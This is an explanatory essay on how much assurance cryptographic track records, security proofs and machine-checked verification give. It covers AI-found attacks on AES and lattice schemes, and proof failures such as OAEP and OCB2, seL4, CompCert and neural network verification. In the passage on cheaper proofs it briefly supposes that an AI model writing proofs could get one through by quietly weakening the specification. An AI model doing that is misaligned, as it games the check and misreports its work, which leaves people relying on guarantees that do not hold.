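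The most natural guess is one of the older public-key methods, such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, because those are the methods everybody recommends replacing. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, had named two possibilities on the day of the NSA's announcement, in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind these older methods, or the NSA was worried about lattices. The companies' statement counts against the lattice explanation but does not confirm the other.

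Outsiders cannot check a secret result, so this disclosure is weaker evidence than the HAWK program, which anyone can run. But the two companies have also acted on it at some expense. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. It is unlikely that they would do that, and that the government would join in, without a real result.

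The NSA's advice was for owners and suppliers of national security systems, which handle things like intelligence and the command of weapons. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, they should

- list every place where their systems depend on cryptography,
- give priority to the NSA's approved set of post-quantum methods and require it when they buy equipment,
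- deal early with the signatures that protect built-in software, since some devices cannot change them after purchase, and
- leave enough memory and processing power to swap algorithms again later.

The agency also recommended moving web servers to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, because this change of settings can reduce the risk quickly, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Owners should isolate and monitor systems they cannot upgrade. The approved algorithms still include AES, with its longest key.

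### What a clean record is worth

AES has been a standard for 25 years without a practical break. Treated as a bare statistic, that is surprisingly little. By the 3/n rule, 25 years without a failure support only the claim that the yearly rate of breaks is below 3/25, or 12%. At that rate the chance of a break in the next ten years would be

1 − e^(−0.12 × 10) ≈ 70%

The estimate improves if it also counts the other four finalists of 1999, as regulators do when they judge a new airliner by the record of related models. Nobody has published a practical break of any of them, so the five ciphers together have gone about 135 years without one, which lowers the ten-year figure to about 20%. That may still overstate the danger to AES, because it counts only whether a cipher was broken. It ignores that attacks on AES have not gone beyond seven rounds since 2000, and that designers understand quite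 well why they fail after that.

Both calculations also assume that the coming years will resemble the past ones. The Francis Scott Key Bridge had survived an earlier collision, but with a much smaller ship than the Dali. Similarly, a cipher that has withstood every human attacker may not withstand a new kind of attacker. Skilled effort, from as many different approaches as possible, is a better measure of a cipher's record than years. SIKE lasted eleven years but had received little effort of the right kind. If AI models can do in months the work that took people decades, the old record will count for less, but a new record of failed attacks could build up much faster.

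The published evidence so far suggests that AES's record of failed attacks was a fairly reliable guide to its strength. Mythos spent about a week on AES, which people had worked on for over twenty years, and found a faster version of an old attack but broke no additional rounds. The same model broke HAWK, which had a much shorter record, in 60 hours. These results are what one would expect if heavy human scrutiny finds most weaknesses. But they come from two attempts by one company, which chose what to publish. Different, unreleased models found the December weaknesses, and nobody has publicly reported how those models did on AES.

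Keeping the December methods secret also makes the public record less reliable. A list of failed attacks is good evidence only if successful attacks would be published too, and they have not always been. IBM's designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 but kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. The public learned of the technique only around 1990, from the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir. In the 1980s, an outsider who relied on the published literature would have overestimated the strength of several ciphers. There are good reasons for secrecy while banks and governments are still replacing vulnerable systems, but it means outsiders can no longer assume that a scheme is sound because nobody has published a break.

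A broken cipher is in one way easier to replace than a bridge, since a new one can be installed through a software update. But an update cannot protect encrypted messages that someone else has already copied. According to CBS News, the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later.

As a precaution, the newest version of TLS can combine a post-quantum algorithm with a conventional one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Like a second hydraulic system, this helps as long as no single cause defeats both. The two algorithms rely on different mathematical problems, so there is good reason to expect that the same method of attack will not work on each. But a capable enough model could attack them separately. Weaknesses found by the same attacker within a few years of each other are not independent, so the chance of both algorithms being broken cannot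 be calculated by multiplying the two probabilities.

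## What security proofs in cryptography establish

Cryptographers offer security proofs as evidence in addition to failed attacks. Many of the schemes that protect web traffic have a published proof, which can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Most security proofs depend on an unproved mathematical assumption, with the one-time pad's proof as the main exception.

### One encrypted bit

The pad works on bits as well as on letters. The sender flips a fair coin for each bit of the message and shares the results with the receiver beforehand. On tails the sender transmits the bit unchanged, and on heads the opposite bit.

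Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An eavesdropper who knows the sender is already 90% sure that the answer is yes, and now intercepts a 1. It may be a yes that the coin left alone or a no that the coin reversed, and the coin was equally likely to do either. The chance that the message is yes is therefore

(0.9 × ½) / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 0.9

The eavesdropper is exactly as sure as before.

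The proof assumes a fair coin. If the coin lands tails 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.54/0.58, or about 93%, so the ciphertext reveals some information about the message. The proof also covers only secrecy. Someone who flips a bit of the ciphertext in transit flips the same bit of the message, and the receiver cannot detect the change.

Claude Shannon also showed that a key shorter than the message cannot give perfect secrecy. With a 100-bit message and a 99-bit key, a given ciphertext can decrypt to at most 2⁹⁹ messages, one for each key, which is half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages. An eavesdropper with enough computing power could rule out the rest. Using the same key twice is worse, because anyone who combines the two ciphertexts cancels the key and is left with the difference between the two messages. Some Soviet pads in the 1940s contained duplicated pages, which eventually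 let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

### How a reduction works

For schemes with short keys, cryptographers use a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. Michael Rabin published one of the simplest in 1979. The owner of the key multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product, N. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. The problem assumed to be hard is factoring N, or finding the two primes from their product.

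Suppose somebody has a program that undoes this encryption. With N = 77, which is far too small for real use, one could use the program to factor N:

1. Pick a random number, say 9. Its square is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77.
2. Give the 4 to the program and ask which number was encrypted.
3. Four numbers have squares that leave 4, namely 2, 9, 68 and 75. The program cannot tell which one came from step 1, so its answer is as likely to be 2 or 75 as 9 or 68.
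4. If the answer is 2, subtract it from 9. The result, 7, is one of the primes. An answer of 75 gives a difference of 66, which shares the other prime, 11, with 77. If the answer is 9 or 68, start again with a new number.

This works because 9² − 2² = (9 − 2)(9 + 2) = 7 × 11. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so it takes two calls to the program on average. The same steps work for an N with hundreds of digits, so if factoring such numbers is infeasible, no efficient program can undo the encryption. The argument doesn't depend on how the program works, so it also covers methods nobody has invented.

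However, the proof covers only attackers who have nothing but the public key. An attacker who can persuade the key's owner to decrypt chosen numbers can follow the same four steps, with the owner in place of the program, and soon find the primes. Rabin's proof is correct, but its steps can also be used to break the scheme in a situation the proof leaves out. Later definitions of security therefore let the attacker ask for decryptions of anything except the message under attack.

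### Why the assumption stays

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Mathematicians have spent centuries looking for a fast method, and Peter Shor found one in 1994 that needs a large quantum computer. A hardness assumption is an unproved belief that nobody can solve a certain problem with feasible effort.

Proving a short-key scheme secure without any unproven assumption would also prove that P and NP differ, because anyone can quickly check a guessed key. Whether they differ was still an open question in late November 2026. If they were equal, almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice", the cryptographer Nicky Mouha said in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to prove a scheme secure, because it would show only that some problems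 are hard in their worst cases, and a scheme needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

Widely trusted assumptions of this kind can turn out to be false. Since 1999 many computer scientists had relied on the exponential time hypothesis. It says that any method of deciding whether a list of simple conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold together needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this is false. Lance Fortnow had not checked the proof when he wrote Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis is "toast". The new method does not show that P = NP, and it gives no new results for several famous problems.

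Its savings also appear only at enormous sizes. The exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n), not a fixed share of n. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97 million, only slightly below the exponent of 1 million for trying every combination.

### How much strength a proof loses

Rabin's reduction has to run the attacker's program about twice. Other reductions have to run it far more often, which weakens their guarantees correspondingly. Suppose a trillion people, or about 2⁴⁰, use a scheme, and an attacker wants to break any one of their keys. The reduction hides its hard problem in one randomly chosen person's key and succeeds only if the attacker breaks that key. The chance of this is one in 2⁴⁰, so the reduction needs about 2⁴⁰ runs.

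Now suppose that the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps. If an attacker could break a key in 2⁸⁸ steps, the reduction would solve the problem in

2⁴⁰ × 2⁸⁸ = 2¹²⁸

steps, which contradicts nothing. The proof rules out only attackers who need fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps, so a problem of 128-bit hardness gives a guarantee of 88 bits. The billion machines that would need trillions of years to try every 128-bit key could do 2⁸⁸ steps in about ten years.

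With a loss of this size, the proof does not rule out attacks that take between 2⁸⁸ and 2¹²⁸ operations, though such attacks may not exist. A designer who wants a 128-bit guarantee can start from a problem of 168-bit hardness, but this requires larger keys and slows calculation. In practice, designers often choose key sizes as if the reduction had no loss.

### Proofs that were wrong

Everything so far assumes that the proof is correct. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of scrambling a message with random data before encrypting it with RSA, the best-known public-key method. They offered a proof that OAEP, used with RSA or any similar function that is hard to reverse, was safe even against attackers who can request decryptions. OAEP became part of encryption standards.

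The difficulty in such a proof is that the reduction must answer the attacker's decryption requests without having the key. Bellare and Rogaway argued that anyone who builds a valid ciphertext first has to call certain scrambling functions, and the reduction can see those calls. It rejects any ciphertext that no earlier call explains. In 2000 Victor Shoup pointed out that an attacker who already holds one valid ciphertext might alter it into another without making the calls. The reduction would then reject a ciphertext that the real owner would accept, and the attacker would no longer be in the situation the proof assumes. Shoup also showed that no reduction of the standard kind could repair the proof for every function that is hard to reverse.

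In 2001 Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern used a special property of RSA to give a new proof that OAEP is secure with RSA, though their proof gives a weaker guarantee than the old one had seemed to give. People had used OAEP with RSA for years on the basis of an invalid proof, although its conclusion turned out to be right.

The security proof for OCB2 was wrong, and so was its conclusion. OCB2 is a way of using a cipher such as AES to keep a long message secret and let the receiver detect tampering. Rogaway published it with the proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu, of the Japanese company NEC, found that an attacker who sees the encryption of a single message of their choice can compute a forgery that the receiver will accept. Within weeks, other cryptographers extended the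 attack to decrypt messages.

The flaw was small. The proof described OCB2 as built from two versions of one component and relied on the condition that nobody used both versions with the same setting, but the way OCB2 handled the last block of a message could break that condition. The attack works with any cipher, however strong, so it does not depend on a weakness in AES. The proof was public for 14 years before anybody reported the mistake.

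### The argument over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes had been criticizing such proofs since 2004, in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* and a series of later papers. They objected to the name "provable security" because customers take it to mean an unconditional guarantee, when a reduction proves only a conditional statement. They also said that authors seldom work out how much strength their reductions lose. For one random number generator, at a commonly recommended size, they calculated that the guarantee covered only attacks that take less than one step. They also doubted that many people read long proofs closely enough to find mistakes, and the history of OCB2 tends to support them.

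Oded Goldreich, a theorist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their criticism rested on philosophical flaws and on misconceptions about theoretical research. Other defenders concede more to the critics but say a conditional proof is still useful because it lets cryptanalysts concentrate on a few problems, such as factoring, instead of examining thousands of schemes one at a time. They add that writing a proof forces a designer to state what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, and that a wrong proof is a reason to check proofs better.

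The history of RSA encryption supports the defenders of security proofs. The scrambling method that OAEP replaced had no proof, and in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt a message by sending the key's owner about a million altered ciphertexts and noting which ones caused an error. Nobody has found such an attack on correctly implemented OAEP. In 2001 James Manger showed that if an incorrect implementation reveals which internal check failed, an attacker can decrypt a message with about a thousand queries. So even a faulty proof was a better guide than no proof, though it could not protect people from software that leaked information through its error messages.

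Koblitz and Menezes seem right about the numbers, and defenders of security proofs seem right about the design. A reduction is good evidence that a scheme has no foolish flaw in how its parts fit together, but much weaker evidence that any particular key length is secure. Designers mostly choose key lengths by estimating how much computation the best known attacks on the underlying problem would need, so they still rely on a record of failed attacks. Concentrating that scrutiny on a few problems also means that one discovery can weaken many schemes at once.

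### Equations with errors

Lattice cryptography is currently the main example. The lattice schemes ML-KEM, a method for two people to agree on a key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, are the principal new American standards for resisting attacks by quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company.

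Both depend on a problem called learning with errors. The owner of a key chooses two secret numbers, a and b, and publishes equations about them, keeping only remainders after division by 17. If a is 3 and b is 5, then 2a + 7b is 41, which leaves 7. School algebra could find a and b from exact equations, so the owner adds a small random error to each remainder, publishing 8 instead of 7, for example. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow as the algebra proceeds until they hide the solution.

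In 2005 Oded Regev gave a reduction for the learning with errors problem, showing that anyone who could solve randomly chosen cases could also, with a quantum computer, solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. This is close to what a designer wants, because keys are random cases of the problem. But Koblitz and Menezes, with Sanjit Chatterjee and Palash Sarkar, calculated in 2016 that the reduction loses so much strength that it guarantees nothing at practical sizes.

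The standards also use a modified version of the problem. Schemes with fully random equations, known as unstructured lattice schemes, need large keys. FrodoKEM, the best-known example, has public keys about 12 times as long as those of the smallest version of ML-KEM. ML-KEM saves space by giving its equations a pattern, so that 256 numbers determine a block of 65,536. Cryptographers could not rule out an attack that exploits the pattern, but the best practical attacks did not use it.

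### The November 2026 papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers that its unreleased Claude models produced. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. The other three support unstructured lattices. Anthropic had sent drafts to cryptographers and the American government two weeks earlier, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

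The new algorithm's running time depends on n, the length of the pattern, and k, the rank, which is the number of patterned pieces in the secret. ML-KEM has n = 256 and a k of 2, 3 or 4. Until now, cryptographers expected the work to grow exponentially with n, so that doubling n would roughly double the exponent. The new time is roughly

n^(f(k) × log n)

where f(k) is some polynomial in k. With logarithms to base 2, this equals 2^(f(k) × (log n)²). Doubling n from 256 to 512 takes (log n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by only 27%. Such growth is called quasi-polynomial, and it is far slower than exponential growth.

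If f(k) were 1, breaking ML-KEM would take about 2⁶⁴ operations and the standard would be in serious trouble, but f(k) is much larger. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers launched the day before, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That corresponds to an f(k) well above 15. CIRG called the scale of the new attack "galactic". The older attacks are also far too slow to be practical, but they need vastly fewer operations.

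The design of the standards also limits the effect of the result. The algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise the rank, k, for more security. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that the computation required is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. FN-DSA, another signature scheme NIST selected, is more exposed because its stronger version doubles n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, includes it among the schemes whose strength cryptographers should reassess, but recommends that people who use any of the three do nothing for now.

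Before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) had written more starkly in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result is correct, the structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. This is compatible with Ryan's advice about the keys that people use, because Aaronson was describing how the problem behaves as it grows without limit. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, makes the general point that a weaker hardness assumption does not necessarily mean a broken standard. The reduction for ML-KEM still holds, since anyone who breaks the scheme can solve the patterned problem, but there is now less reason to believe that the problem will stay hard.

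How much less is a matter of judgement. The Block reported that Anthropic called the result "a limited signal" that people could find weaknesses in structured lattices in future. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher who favours signatures without lattices, said that "history points to large constants melting". The constant in the formula above would have to fall from more than 15 to about 2 before the attack took 2¹²⁸ operations, and the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has built. Another recent attack, separate from this one, uses OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers.

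CIRG advised continuing the move to the new standards, because far smaller quantum computers would break the older systems. It recommended using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. It also urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are slower. NIST has already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

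### What people have not checked

In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, and two readers found a fatal error within about a week. A similar claim by Daniel Simon lasted until August 2026, when three researchers proved that the algorithm itself could not work, so repairing the argument would not help, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

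No suitable quantum computer exists, so nobody can test the November algorithm by running it, as anyone could with the HAWK attack, and its credibility depends on the proof. Martin reported on 1 December that no independent human mathematicians had yet checked Anthropic's proofs. CIRG called its statement an initial assessment, and it used AI models to help estimate how much computation the attack would need.

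An error in the first paper would be good news for users of ML-KEM. Errors in the other three would matter more, since they would make unstructured lattices look safer than they are. CIRG also counted Anthropic's report that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence for them. That evidence is one company's record of failed attacks, and CIRG asked AI laboratories to say what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Panel member Vinod Vaikuntanathan said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography are the only thing that would "make us trust cryptography more".

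Anthropic published versions of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That should catch the kind of error that went unnoticed in OCB2's proof for 14 years. But Lean checks a proof against a formal statement of the theorem, and by Anthropic's account only AI models have compared those statements with the papers. If a statement differs from what the paper claims, the computer will have verified a different theorem.

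## Machine-checked proofs of software and their limits

Anthropic's lattice proofs were pure mathematics, but programmers can use the same kind of checking tool on software. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program or circuit model meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the system must and must not do. Software with such a proof has a guarantee in the strict sense.

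### A proof about a small program

Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. It stores the first number as m, goes through the rest one by one, and replaces m whenever it meets a larger number. At the end it returns m. A specification for it could have three parts:

- The list contains at least one number when the program starts.
- The result is at least as large as every number in the list.
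- The result is itself in the list.

The first part is a precondition, which the user of the program has to ensure, and the other two are postconditions, which the program has to achieve.

Tests cannot cover every list that a program for finding the largest number might be given. There are 2¹²⁸ possible lists of just two 64-bit numbers, as many as there are 128-bit AES keys. A proof covers every list by using an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. For this program, the invariant is that after it has looked at k numbers, the variable m holds the largest of them.

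The invariant is true for k = 1, because m is then the first number. Suppose it is true for some k. If the next number is larger than m, the program replaces m with it, and the new m is the largest of the k + 1 numbers. Otherwise, m stays the same and is still the largest. The invariant therefore holds to the end of the list, where it implies both postconditions. A proof checker checks these steps mechanically. If the programmer had typed "smaller" instead of "larger", the proof would fail at the second step.

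The third part of the specification is easy to forget. Without it, a program that ignored the list and always returned the highest number the computer can represent could also be proved to meet the specification.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system has unlimited access to the machine, so an error there can undermine every other program. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of processor-specific assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) present in *seL4* what they believe is the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

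The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification defines the effect of each request that a program can make. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds everything needed for speed. The team proved that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one can do. Their model puts no limits on the programs that run on top of the kernel, so the proof also covers malicious ones. The proof implies that, if its assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed request can subvert it.

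The proof has 200,000 lines and covers 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code, with about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Most of the first stage of the proof went into more than 150 invariants. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, had to show that every kernel operation preserves them. One invariant is that if an object x in the kernel's memory refers to an object y, then y leads back to x.

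All this took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on general tools and research. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected that a second, similar kernel would need about six person-years of proof. Changes also require more proof. One small new feature took a day to write and less than a week to prove, but a large extension took another one and a half to two person-years of proof. Owners of a verified program therefore have a reason to avoid changing it, as airliner manufacturers avoid changing a proven design.

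Students using the kernel and programmers adapting it to another processor found 16 defects before the last stage of the proof. The proof then uncovered 144 more. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of tests and use since then, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. They did find small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the developers' own account, but the contrast makes it more believable, since people who were not looking for defects would not have found the others.

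### What the seL4 proof assumes

In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, the program that translates C into instructions for the processor, worked correctly. For some processors, automatic tools now check the translation, so that assumption is gone. The developers list the rest in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are that

- about 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct,
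- the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it,
- the code that manages the processor's caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) works and does not disturb the kernel,
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state, and
- no other device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory directly.

The proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets also depends on the assumption that the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers state that this assumption is false because the model does not cover timing.

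Checking this list is far less work for the kernel's owner than checking the whole program, and each item is specific enough to test. But none of the items is a theorem, so confidence in them has to come from review, tests and use.

### CompCert and the random programs

The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy developed CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. If two answers differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

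"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 errors. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Their method compares the results from different compilers, so it would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared. But the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, whereas the 27 program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed together. They suspect the reason is that compilers differ more in how they represent programs internally.

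CompCert had errors too. One test program checked whether −1 is at most 1, where the 1 was the result of a yes-or-no test. CompCert's translation wrongly gave the result as no, because it compared the two as numbers without a sign, and the bits that stand for −1 then mean 4,294,967,295. This error and five others were in the compiler's front end, which processes the source code before the verified part takes over. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

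Two further errors arose because CompCert's proof was valid for a model of the PowerPC processor that differed slightly from the real processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for a number between −32,768 and 32,767, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected it, as CompCert's developers had expected.

Yang and colleagues found errors in the middle part of every other compiler they tested, but none in the verified middle part of CompCert after about six years of processor time. Regehr, who helped develop the test generator Csmith, later resumed testing CompCert because the assurance from its proof depends on the accuracy of its formal descriptions of C and the processor.

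### Proof in place of tests at Airbus

Airbus has used proof tools in its software development since 2001, as Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. Engineers traditionally test each small function of a flight program separately. For what Airbus calls unit proof, they write the function's preconditions and postconditions, then its code, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the conditions.

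Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that unit proof has replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can easily rerun the proofs when the software changes. Airbus first had to persuade the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative to the rules. The current standard, DO-178C, supports it fully.

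Other tools prove simpler properties of much larger programs. One, Astrée, can show that a program of 500,000 lines never divides by zero or produces a number too large for its storage, the kind of error that destroyed the first Ariane 5. It sometimes raises false alarms, but almost never on the type of control program it was built for. Another tool calculates an upper limit on how long each task can take, so engineers can be sure the controls respond in time.

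Airbus still tests whole programs because engineers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, which proof tools cannot use. They also test timing and interaction with the hardware, analyse the compiler's output, and search by hand for code that can never run.

Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. Boeing's MCAS software met its written requirements, so a proof against those requirements would not have exposed the problem. Moy and Ledinot also note that since the previous version of the standard came out in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Reviews and tests had therefore worked well against the kind of error that proof rules out. Proof has made that record cheaper to maintain, but it is hard to show that proof has made airliners safer.

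### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof of its protocol, the rules that keep the computers consistent even when messages are lost and machines crash. Such protocols are hard to program correctly. In more than eight months, the researchers found no errors in the protocols but 16 bugs elsewhere.

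| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check could never fail, because it tested something already known to be true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |

The code that connects verified software to the rest of the system is usually only a few hundred lines long. In one system, it replaced the old backup of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment would lose both. In another case, code that a tool had generated from a verified function ran out of memory and crashed the server when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

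The other specification bug was in IronFleet, a system built by Microsoft researchers. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a bank that processed a deposit twice would have the wrong balance. IronFleet's program filtered out such duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the filter off, and the checker still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider duplicate filtering part of what they had promised. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

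The three systems were research prototypes, and they are too few to support general conclusions about how often such bugs occur. Still, the pattern matches that of seL4 and CompCert. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts of the three, had no bugs in its connecting code.

### Processors that leak

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in nearly all fast modern processors. To save time, these processors predict which way a program will branch and start running that branch early. Suppose a program has a list of 16 items and checks that a requested item is on the list before reading it. An attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then asks for item 5,000, which would be in memory where the program keeps a secret.

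The processor runs ahead of the program's check, reads a byte of the secret, and uses it as the program would use an item from its list, to fetch data from one of 256 other places in memory. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the fetched data stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 places, and the fastest reveals the byte. A proof that the program never reads beyond its list would still be valid, but only for a model in which processors do not run ahead.

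Timing can also expose an AES key. Common AES programs combine a byte of the message with a byte of the key, writing a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 elsewhere, and look up the result in a table. Looking up a recently used entry takes less time. Suppose an attacker knows that the message byte was 7 (00000111) and works out from the timing that the program looked up position 20 (00010100). The key byte must then be 19 (00010011). A single measurement is too noisy to reveal the position, so real attacks average timings over a great many messages.

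In this way, a vulnerable program can leak its key within minutes even though the cipher itself is unbroken. Mouha notes that the organisers of the AES competition considered such leaks when they judged the candidates, but that table lookups were thought to be safe from timing attacks. Intel later built AES instructions into its processors, largely to remove the problem, and almost all modern 64-bit processors have them.

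A proof that a program always computes the right ciphertext gives no protection here, because the vulnerable program does compute it. Hardware faults can also make the result wrong. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some parts of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring parts it has no permission to touch. This violates the assumption in seL4's proof that the hardware behaves as modelled.

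### Cheaper proofs

Writing the proof was by far the largest part of the work on seL4, and since 2025 AI models have become much better at this kind of work. The Lean versions of Anthropic's lattice papers are one result. Proofs suit AI models because nobody has to trust the model. If a step is wrong, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, thousands of times if necessary, without anyone reading the attempts. Mythos's AES attack had no machine-checked proof, so people had to check it.

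The effort that went into seL4 gives a rough idea of how much work a model could save. Design, programming and the two specifications took just under three person-years, and the proof specific to the kernel took 11. If a model could do all of the proof without human help, a similar project would need about a fifth of the human work. But the proof also helped people find mistakes. In its first stage they made about 500 changes to the two specifications, around half of them related to errors in the design or the algorithms. A model working alone would have to report such errors. It could also get a proof through by weakening the specification without saying so.

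Someone must still write the right specification. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not show that the specification describes what users expect, though it is simpler than the program and about a third as long in the same notation. Making proofs easier to produce does not make the specification easier to get right. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, argues that the formal specification of Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, covers only the core, and that the rest of a real system is only as sound as the assumptions of the person or language model that programs it.

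Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that helps find gaps in a specification. It damages the program, for instance by deleting a line, and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require whatever that line did. A person then has to decide whether users need it.

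## What kinds of assurance a trained neural network has today

A trained neural network is a program, so a machine-checked proof can cover it too, if someone can state exactly what the network must do. So far this has worked only for networks much smaller than a chatbot, and for fairly modest claims about what they do.

### Proofs about networks

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a system that computes which way an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first stored the advice for every situation in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, they trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers that describe the other aircraft's position, direction and speed, and the unmanned aircraft's own speed. It returns a score for each of five options, such as a sharp left turn or no turn.

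In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a tool that could prove statements about these networks. For 42 of the 45, they proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds, the network never advises flying on unchanged. Reluplex also found situations where some of the networks broke other rules on the list.

A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, the range of each unit's value. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One unit adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so both results lie between −2 and 2. If a unit in the next layer adds these results, the simplest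 method gives a range of −4 to 4. But the second input cancels out, so the sum is twice the first input and lies between −2 and 2. The calculated range is never too narrow, so the verifier will not certify a false statement, but it may be too wide for the verifier to certify a true one.

This excess grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a calculation between two processors, they had to use the simple method for part of the network. For a network two layers deep, their limits almost exactly matched those of a better method. With four layers the limits were off by between 2.5 and 5.6, and with six layers by 750 or more. The limits were still correct, but so loose that they gave almost no information.

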